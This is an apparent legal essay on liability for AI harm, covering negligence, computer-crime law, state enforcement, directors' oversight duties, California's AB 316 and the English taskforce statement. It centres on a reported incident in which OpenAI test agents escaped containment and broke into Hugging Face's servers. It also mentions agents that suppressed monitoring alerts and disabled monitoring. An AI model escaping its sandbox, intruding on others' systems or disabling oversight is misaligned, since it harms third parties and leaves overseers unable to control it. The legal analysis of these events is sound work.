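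Ramakrishnan's second proposal would make this easier to prove. Product liability law already has a malfunction doctrine. If a new car's steering suddenly fails, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Negligence law has a similar, older rule, usually traced to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the judges reasoned that barrels do not ordinarily fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

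Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach the jury with no further evidence of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or if it clearly falls short of the safe performance that people are entitled to expect. The developer could still show the jury what precautions it took, and the jury could find in its favour. The doctrine would be useful to Hugging Face but not essential, because OpenAI has published a great deal about its own mistakes. It would matter more to the victim of a developer that had published nothing.

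The most serious objection is to inferring a developer's carelessness from its model's misconduct. People know from long experience that barrels stay put when workers are careful, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. The gap between test results and real behaviour makes it likely that even careful developers produce models that sometimes commit serious wrongs. If so, a model's misconduct is weak evidence of carelessness, and juries that rely on it might in effect impose liability without fault.

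A plaintiff who cannot show what went wrong inside a model might rely on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient in California woke from appendicitis surgery with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious and could not know who had hurt him, the state's Supreme Court allowed him to call on the doctors and nurses to explain. Similarly, only the developer has the records. But the doctors and nurses could presumably have said what happened, whereas a developer may be unable to explain its model's behaviour and would have to rely on evidence about its testing and safeguards instead. That seems fair when the developer ran a dangerous test, and harsher when an ordinary product fails in a way nobody had seen before.

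A court would also have to decide which behaviour is close enough to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a stranger's servers is an easy case, but an agent that exaggerates during a negotiation, or deletes files because it misread an instruction, is harder to classify.

Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate new risks, or not to disclose what they find, at a time when society depends on them to do both. He calls liability after the event, used alone, "in certain respects perverse", and concludes that regulation before the event is urgently needed. The malfunction doctrine might reduce the problem slightly, because a developer could no longer stop a victim from reaching a jury by keeping quiet. But a company that documents an early warning would still create evidence that it could have foreseen the next incident.

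### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and it allows both criminal prosecution and lawsuits by victims. The Act is attractive for Hugging Face because it treats the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring a system as a recoverable loss, while the economic loss rule may exclude those costs in a negligence claim. But the offences that might apply all require a deliberate act by a person.

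| Section of the CFAA | What the person must do | Required state of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | None, and no damage is needed |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intended the damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about the damage |
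| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but damage and loss must result |

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, identifies section 1030(a)(5)(B) as a possible basis for prosecution. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks. That is a fair description of recklessness but, as Voss observes, recklessness in this section relates only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove intentional access, and no one at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. A civil claim faces a further obstacle because the CFAA rules out suits for negligent software design.

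Cohen and colleagues find support in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 to expose weaknesses in network security. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers at universities and military sites. The appeal court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. So a defendant cannot escape liability merely because a program went on spreading without further orders. But the case helps OpenAI on the most important point, intent, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried, if inadequately, to keep its agents in.

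The same difference weakens the other case the three lawyers cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which Porsche deliberately sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a customer's car. Amazon's suit against Perplexity also concerns access that a company had planned. Perplexity's browser agent logged in to Amazon accounts for their owners. Voss reports that Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but an appeal court put it on hold.

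One suggestion for supplying the missing intent is to treat the model's purpose as the intent that the law requires. Voss rejects this because it comes close to making the model a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 paper, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law has always inferred and attributed intent to decide who should answer for an act, and that courts could attribute an AI system's acts to the people behind it. Voss likes the idea but doubts that existing law allows it. Extending a criminal statute in this way would be a large step, because American courts usually resolve real doubt about such a statute in the defendant's favour.

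Another approach would be to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to do this when deciding what a bank knew about its reporting duties. Different people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem, so the approach seems apt, but even combined, their observations do not amount to knowledge that the agents were entering Hugging Face's servers, let alone an intention that they should.

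LASST relies instead on California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. It alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Leaving the monitors off would therefore help LASST only if someone did so to avoid finding out about the access, and nothing public suggests this. LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

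It is also unclear whether LASST can sue. Only the owner or lessee of a computer can claim directly under the state hacking law, so LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property themselves. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a case brought by a medical association against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI may reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is part of LASST's mission. The group seeks no damages but wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

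In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order cannot create a crime or remove the need for intent, and its wording seems aimed at people who send agents to hack on purpose. There is no public sign of charges against OpenAI. Voss compares the case with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking, but prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

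In England, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the Act may not cover the reckless release of a system that goes on to hack. Section 3 does cover reckless impairment of a computer, but only by a person who knows that their act is unauthorised.

### State attorneys general

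State attorneys general can avoid several of these difficulties. They enforce laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and they generally do not have to show that the state suffered a loss. A false assurance about safety can break these laws even if the company could not have foreseen that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Next Web, they asked the company to halt internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking by complex routes until it could show that it could run them safely. They also told it to preserve records and protect whistleblowers. On August 20, Alabama issued OpenAI a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Its sixteen demands cover any unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model and the names of everyone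 who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test.

Alabama asked what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, which the METR inquiry did not examine. An employee's written warning from May or June would be strong evidence of foreseeability in any later negligence case. But none of the requests mentions Alabama or its consumers, which gives OpenAI grounds to challenge the extent of the state's authority. OpenAI had until September 14 to answer, and Alabama does not appear to have sued since.

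California has gone further. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and then served a subpoena. In one of the two main parts of the November suit, Bonta alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI told the public its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight when they were not. The state has to prove only that the public was likely to be misled, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. If the state wins, the court can order changes and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, though it is unclear how to count violations here. OpenAI may answer that its statements were too general to mislead customers, who were in any case buying different models from the one that led most of the attack.

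Bonta also claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. Lawyers have tried to extend this old doctrine to the marketing of products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Bonta has to persuade the court that an attack on one private company, together with the risk of further attacks, threatens a public right. His case is probably stronger if he can show that the danger continues. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also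 wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

Other legal actions overlap with these claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the intrusion, over the marketing of ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On September 28, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

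### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware's Department of Justice has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Baker reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The department had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier. OpenAI's operating company and the non-profit foundation that controls it are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. California had also negotiated over the restructuring, and its attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

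Directors rarely pay for a company's mistakes. Shareholders who want to hold them liable must usually sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company, so Hugging Face would get nothing. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which arose after a health care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about legal compliance. Carelessness is not enough for liability, which the Delaware Supreme Court later narrowed to directors who utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or who had one and consciously ignored its reports.

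For about two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), such claims almost always failed. That case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

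Containing dangerous models looks mission critical for OpenAI in much the same way. But the company has had a board committee for safety and security since 2024, so a shareholder could not easily claim that it had no system. The shareholder would need evidence that reports from May, June or early July reached directors and that they knowingly did nothing. If the leaders who handled the July 5 incident missed its significance, as OpenAI says, the directors probably knew even less. That would help the directors personally, but it would also suggest that the reporting system worked poorly.

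A 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached, also favours the directors. The board had reportedly heard nothing from its committees about cybersecurity for about two years. The judge still dismissed the shareholders' case, finding poor oversight but not bad faith, and noting that they had not shown that the company broke the law. Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for tolerating illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. A claim against OpenAI's directors would therefore be stronger if a California court had already found that the company broke the state's hacking or consumer laws.

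No Delaware case requires directors to understand how a neural network reaches its output, but they can ask for information that staff can measure, such as how often agents leave their sandboxes, which models are running, and how long it takes to stop them. A board that had asked for the last two might have discovered before July how slowly OpenAI could shut down a family of related models. Staff may also have to tell directors that they cannot explain a model's behaviour. If directors hear this, consider the safeguards and allow testing to continue, the law will usually protect them, even if the decision turns out badly. They are at more risk if they learn of repeated escapes and never follow up. OpenAI's directors have known since July what an escape can lead to, and a court would consider that when judging their response to the next warning.

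## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted on its own

Since January 1, 2026, California has forbidden defendants whose AI has hurt someone to argue in court that the AI acted on its own and nobody at the company chose the harmful act. The ban is in section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which lawyers usually call by its bill number, AB 316. It responds to the worry, debated by philosophers for two decades, that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

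### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from an ordinary view of blame. People answer for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. With a traditional machine, this makes it fairly easy to decide who is responsible. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, and his argument has three steps:

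1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know and control what it would do.
2. Nobody can sufficiently know or control what a learning machine will do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

Most of the paper defends the second step. Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn from the movements of the people who work there, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, at great cost. The engineers chose the learning method, but the lifts have since changed their own settings. Because they learn by trial and error, they must sometimes make errors. In a more worrying example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

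Matthias thinks society will keep using such machines and that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. He concludes that morality and law need a new way to deal with the gap, not that manufacturers should simply go free.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, its commander did not choose these targets, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

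### Knowledge, control and the decision to release

The second step requires more knowledge than the law usually does. Matthias dismisses the reply that a manufacturer may know how its lifts perform on average, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. But Judge Hand held the owner of the *Anna C* partly responsible even though nobody could have known which day she would sink. The Hand formula requires only a probability. A manufacturer that knows its lifts occasionally strand people knows enough to decide whether to install an override button.

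The lifts also keep learning after installation. A chatbot's weights usually stay the same after release, so the developer can test the same network that customers will use. That makes current models somewhat more predictable than Matthias's examples, although agents that save notes and read one another's messages can still change their behaviour during use.

Another objection traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Likewise, a developer can be responsible for releasing a system that it would be unable to control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but adds that a safer alternative may not have existed. That defence is reasonable for his example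 of a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, but not for his example of a galloping toy.

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works for drunk drivers because they know what alcohol does. But if a developer could not have expected a certain kind of harm when it released a system, the release was no more blameworthy than the harm itself. The objection is therefore strong against OpenAI's decision to restart ExploitGym on July 7, after agents had escaped, but weaker against the first release of a new kind of product.

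Control also comes in degrees. Danaher's 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* treats autonomy as a scale on which a landmine scores very low and a driverless car much higher. A company that cannot choose each of an agent's actions can still choose the agent's tools, its access to other systems and how quickly someone can switch it off. Danaher replies that the remaining blame may be weak and that a large team has to share it, so no programmer deserves punishment in proportion to the harm. This is a good defence of individual programmers, but it helps the company less, because the company decided how to divide the work.

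### Paying without blame, and the wish to punish

A company can also owe money without deserving blame. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, proposes that operators and victims should bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers should pay for the rest. This would give manufacturers a reason to invest in safety even when nobody could prove they had been careless. Danaher agrees that strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund could close what he calls the compensation gap.

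He thinks a second gap, the retribution gap, is much harder to close. People who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and compensation does not satisfy them. He cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, in which people matched punishments to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness even if they had said they preferred deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not satisfied with fines on the banks. There are signs of the same reaction to AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for companies that make or use advanced models.

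Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person has escaped it. He worries, though, that the public will punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. That is a reason to expect trouble after a serious accident, but it doesn't show that the company was innocent.

Danaher rejects the idea that a company is reckless, and therefore blameworthy, simply because it builds a highly autonomous machine. He says that we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way, and that it would be unfair if the machine's behaviour was truly beyond what its designers could reasonably expect. The second point is less persuasive now than it was in 2016, because developers have since published many accounts of agents getting around restrictions. A company that ignores those accounts is taking a risk it knows about, but one that takes the risk seriously and adds sensible safeguards still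 does not seem reckless.

Danaher is more open to a rule that makes senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Announcing the rule in advance would give managers fair warning and a reason to install kill switches. But the rule could also lead to injustice. In 1946 the United States executed a Japanese general, Tomoyuki Yamashita, for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they had done. Danaher also fears that the rule would discourage useful inventions and be hard to apply to loose networks of developers without managers.

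These objections leave a much smaller gap than the one Matthias described. The remaining gap covers cases where a company took reasonable care and its system caused a kind of harm nobody could have expected. In most other cases, someone made a choice that others can fairly criticise.

Juries may not see it that way, because people readily blame machines. In a 2006 study that Danaher discusses, Kim and Hinds found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. Danaher warns that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that would otherwise fall on them. A defendant's lawyers could similarly try to shift blame to the AI at trial.

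### What section 1714.46 forbids and allows

California Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced AB 316 in January 2025. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the governor signed it on October 13.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The original text of Krell's bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), covered only those who developed or used the AI. The final law also covers those who modified it, including companies that adapt someone else's model. In its analysis, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interprets the definition of AI as covering everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

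The law firm Baker Botts points out that the ban applies along the whole supply chain, even to a business that bought an AI tool and knows little about how it works. If one of the car rental firms in the PocketOS case sued under California law, the ban would apply to Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS.

The legislature was mainly concerned that a company might present its own AI's decision as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm. The ban rules out this argument, and English law reaches much the same result because it doesn't treat an AI as a legal person. The ban probably also rules out a variation that the privacy committee mentions, in which the owner of a rogue AI claims that the AI exceeded its duties, like an employee who does something entirely outside the job.

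Under subdivision (c), a defendant may still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of "any other person or entity". An AI is presumably neither, so a jury could assign some of the fault to a careless user, for example, but not to the AI.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final vote, has an example that makes the distinction easier to see. XYZ Corp. sells navigation software for driverless cars. To save money, it skips several recommended safety protocols and does not properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car reaches an unmarked road closure, misreads it and accelerates, severely injuring a pedestrian. XYZ has several possible arguments:

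| XYZ's argument | Does the law allow it? | Strength on these facts |
|---|---|---|
| The software decided by itself to accelerate | No | Irrelevant |
| No reasonable firm could have foreseen this | Yes | Weak, because road closures are common |
| Proper testing would not have prevented the crash | Yes | Depends on the technical evidence |
| The car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override | Yes | Could reduce what XYZ pays |

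Now suppose that XYZ had followed every protocol and tested the software on thousands of road closures. The crash happened because low sun on a new kind of reflective sheeting made the software misread the road, a problem nobody in the industry had come across before. The software is as autonomous as it was in the first version of the example, and XYZ still may not use the defence that the AI acted on its own. But XYZ can make a good case that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the failure, and the pedestrian may well lose a negligence claim. Even if the court defines the harm broadly, as any misreading of the road, XYZ can argue that it took reasonable care.

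### How much the ban changes

The ban changes little in negligence cases. Courts generally treat an intervening event as breaking causation only if it was hard to foresee, so blaming the AI would probably have failed anyway when its behaviour was foreseeable. When the behaviour was unforeseeable, the company can usually still argue this under subdivision (c), without mentioning autonomy. In Matthias's terms, a company in California can no longer excuse itself by saying that it did not control its machine, but it can still argue that it could not have known what the machine would do.

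The ban may barely change the evidence presented in court. An expert witness for the developer could still explain that a model learned some behaviour in a way nobody anticipated. The developer's lawyers could use this testimony to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but they could not ask the jury to blame the model. Judges may find this distinction hard to enforce, and may have to explain it carefully to juries.

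The Assembly's analysis says that the bill seeks to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", which seems to contradict subdivision (c). That sentence is probably out of date. The privacy committee quoted the same words from an earlier analysis in May 2025, and the legislature did not add subdivision (c) until September. A claimant could cite the sentence, but courts normally follow the text of a law when it is clear, and this text expressly mentions foreseeability.

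The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had successfully used the defence that the ban removed. Its one example of an attempt is a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline refused to give him the discount, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. According to the Judiciary Committee, the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity. But in the passage that the privacy committee quotes, the tribunal says only that Air Canada was suggesting this "in effect", so the phrase may have been the tribunal's summary of a less unusual argument.

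The ban could still be useful because it settles a question that might otherwise have taken years of appeals, and it stops lawyers from encouraging jurors to blame the machine. The privacy committee expects that some AI actions will eventually be impossible to trace to any human design choice, and thinks the law could make a real difference then. That is probably too optimistic while subdivision (c) exists, because a company could most plausibly say in those cases that it foresaw nothing.

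Companies will therefore put more effort into the arguments that remain. Baker Botts advises them to keep records of testing, monitoring, human oversight and model updates. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors could treat an AI's unexpected conduct as something the company should have guarded against, so companies may need good records.

### The debate in the legislature

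Krell's main concern was harm to children. In a statement after the signing, she said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide, and called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Two groups that campaign on children's safety, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, sponsored the bill. They argued that companies that profit from a machine's autonomy should not be able to use it as an excuse. The Institute also objected to waiting for the courts, which it said had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

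Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, more modestly called the bill "a small step" that would not make it easier for victims to prove their cases. This seems the most accurate description from either side.

TechNet, a technology lobby group, said that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI, because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The privacy committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and that the defence was only theoretical. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the legislature was restricting defences before anyone had settled when victims could sue. The complaint has some merit, since the law does not specify who owes a duty of care or what counts as reasonable testing. But the legislature could exclude a bad defence without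 answering those questions.

By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower objection. They understood why the state wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI, but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved. The fear was reasonable because the bill then contained only the ban. The Senate committee answered that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The September 2 amendment put much of that assurance into the law.

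It is unclear whether the amendment satisfied the two groups. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) still lists them as opponents, but the list was checked on the day of the amendment, and the analysis quotes their earlier objection. It also warns that the bill might lead to more lawsuits and more wins for claimants, with each day in court costing about $10,500 in staff time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that no defendant had ever won with the argument.

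### Use in court during 2026

No court seems to have published a ruling that applies section 1714.46. In a February article in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, Zaharoff (2026) expected California's new AI laws to affect litigation but said the courts would have to determine their reach.

The main defences in current cases do not rely on the claim that the AI acted on its own. In November 2025, OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Subdivision (c) allows this argument because it is about causation.

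LASST's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion could produce an early ruling on AB 316, because the complaint cites the law and the intrusion happened after it took effect. But OpenAI has little need for the defence that the law bans, because it can answer the claim of knowing access by saying that its staff did not know what the agents were doing.

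## The English legal statement on AI harm and the division of blame along the supply chain

England has no equivalent of AB 316, and its courts do not yet seem to have decided a negligence claim over harm caused by an AI system. The fullest guide to how they might decide one is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026.

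### What authority the statement has

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. Two other judges are members, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. The statement does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its warning that nobody should rely on it in "any particular circumstances". But in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court adopted the reasoning in the taskforce's earlier work when it treated Bitcoin as property.

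The taskforce exists to promote the use of English law, so its finding that English law is adequate is unsurprising. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team "deliberately avoided" giving an opinion on what the law should be. The statement's conclusion that a developer is unlikely to be liable is therefore a prediction of what a court would do, not a defence of that result.

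The statement covers only unintended harm and leaves out data protection, intellectual property, competition law and questions specific to public authorities, among other subjects. The taskforce consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and kept its main conclusions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) identifies four main changes, which concern non-delegable duties, causation, the claimant's own carelessness and defamation.

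### Why vicarious liability does not fit a machine

Vicarious liability passes an employee's own liability on to the employer. An AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so it has no liability to pass on. An employer is still vicariously liable when an employee uses AI carelessly.

Some American writers would go further. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend an employer's liability to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users. A court would then ask whether the agent's act would have been wrongful if a human had done it, and a firm might have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well. That is probably too big a step for an English judge to take without Parliament. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce does accept that highly autonomous systems may be difficult to deal with unless the existing law develops.

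### Judging the care behind opaque software

To decide whether the makers of ordinary software took reasonable care, a court can examine the code they wrote. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that for learned software, a court would under the statement look at the data the developers supplied and how they tested the output.

The statement cites *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading software. That approach is less helpful for a learned model, because the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules that a person chose.

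Mandagere adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the software failed. Read broadly, this would excuse too much, since learned systems often reach their goals in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) suggests a narrower reading. Workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On this approach, a developer is not excused just because a foreseeable kind of harm happened in an unusual way, though the unusual cause may still help show that sensible testing would have missed the problem.

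The English legal statement's general rule, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce that wrote it compares the AI to a child, whose decisions do not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. The comparison works quite well, because English parents are not vicariously liable for their children either, though they can be liable for supervising them badly.

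### The hospital and the missed tumour

The statement's main example of a supply chain is a National Health Service hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. Suppose the application builder adapted another firm's general-purpose model to make the tool, which marks suspicious areas on scans. The tool classifies a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient's cancer spreads before anyone finds it.

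The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the tool. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), courts will probably keep the usual test for doctors, which is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A radiologist who did not understand the tool, or who barely looked at the scan, would probably fail this test, and the trust would be liable as employer. Refusing to use a tool that is very good at finding tumours could also be negligent. But a radiologist has done nothing wrong by relying on the tool if a competent radiologist would have done the same.

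The patient may still have a claim against the trust under the law of non-delegable duties, which the draft did not discuss. Someone who owes such a duty must ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. The UK Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A pupil had suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson taught by an outside contractor, and the court held that the education authority could not escape its duty by hiring someone else. The taskforce reasons that diagnosis is an integral part of the care a trust undertakes to provide, so the trust cannot defend the claim by blaming the tool's builder. A&O Shearman and Mishcon de Reya both read this as making the trust liable even if it chose and used the tool with care.

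Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) quotes the last condition of the *Woodland* test, which is that the third party has been negligent "in the performance of the very function" that the defendant delegated. Software cannot be negligent, so although the duty spares the patient from proving that the trust was careless, the patient presumably still has to prove that the builder was.

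Buying a tool may also not count as delegating a task. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made metal tool blinded a worker in one eye. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence. Parliament reversed that rule for employees ten years later, but not for patients. A court would have to decide whether the diagnostic tool is more like the swimming teacher or the metal tool. The more of the reading it does by itself, the more it resembles the teacher. Beuermann (2024), in *Do Hospitals Owe a So-Called ‘Non-Delegable’ Duty of Care to their Patients?*, disputes the assumption that hospitals owe patients a non-delegable duty at all. She notes that no higher court had relied on such a duty to hold a hospital liable for a third party's wrong.

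If the trust does pay, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets it recover a share from anyone else who is liable to the patient for the same damage. So whether the builder owed the patient its own duty matters to the trust as well as the patient. According to the statement, the builder may have owed one if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to spot, and that the errors would cause harm. All three conditions are plausible for a product whose only purpose is reading scans.

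The taskforce relies here on *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which Canada's Supreme Court held a breast implant manufacturer liable to a patient because it had not properly warned her surgeon that implants could rupture. A builder that tells hospitals which tumours its tool tends to miss is therefore in a better position than one that does not.

Sending out safety updates may make a builder more likely to owe a duty of care, because it suggests that the builder has taken responsibility for the risk. A&O Shearman doubt that this will discourage updates, because leaving a known fault alone makes an accident more likely, and the builder will look careless if a court finds a duty anyway.

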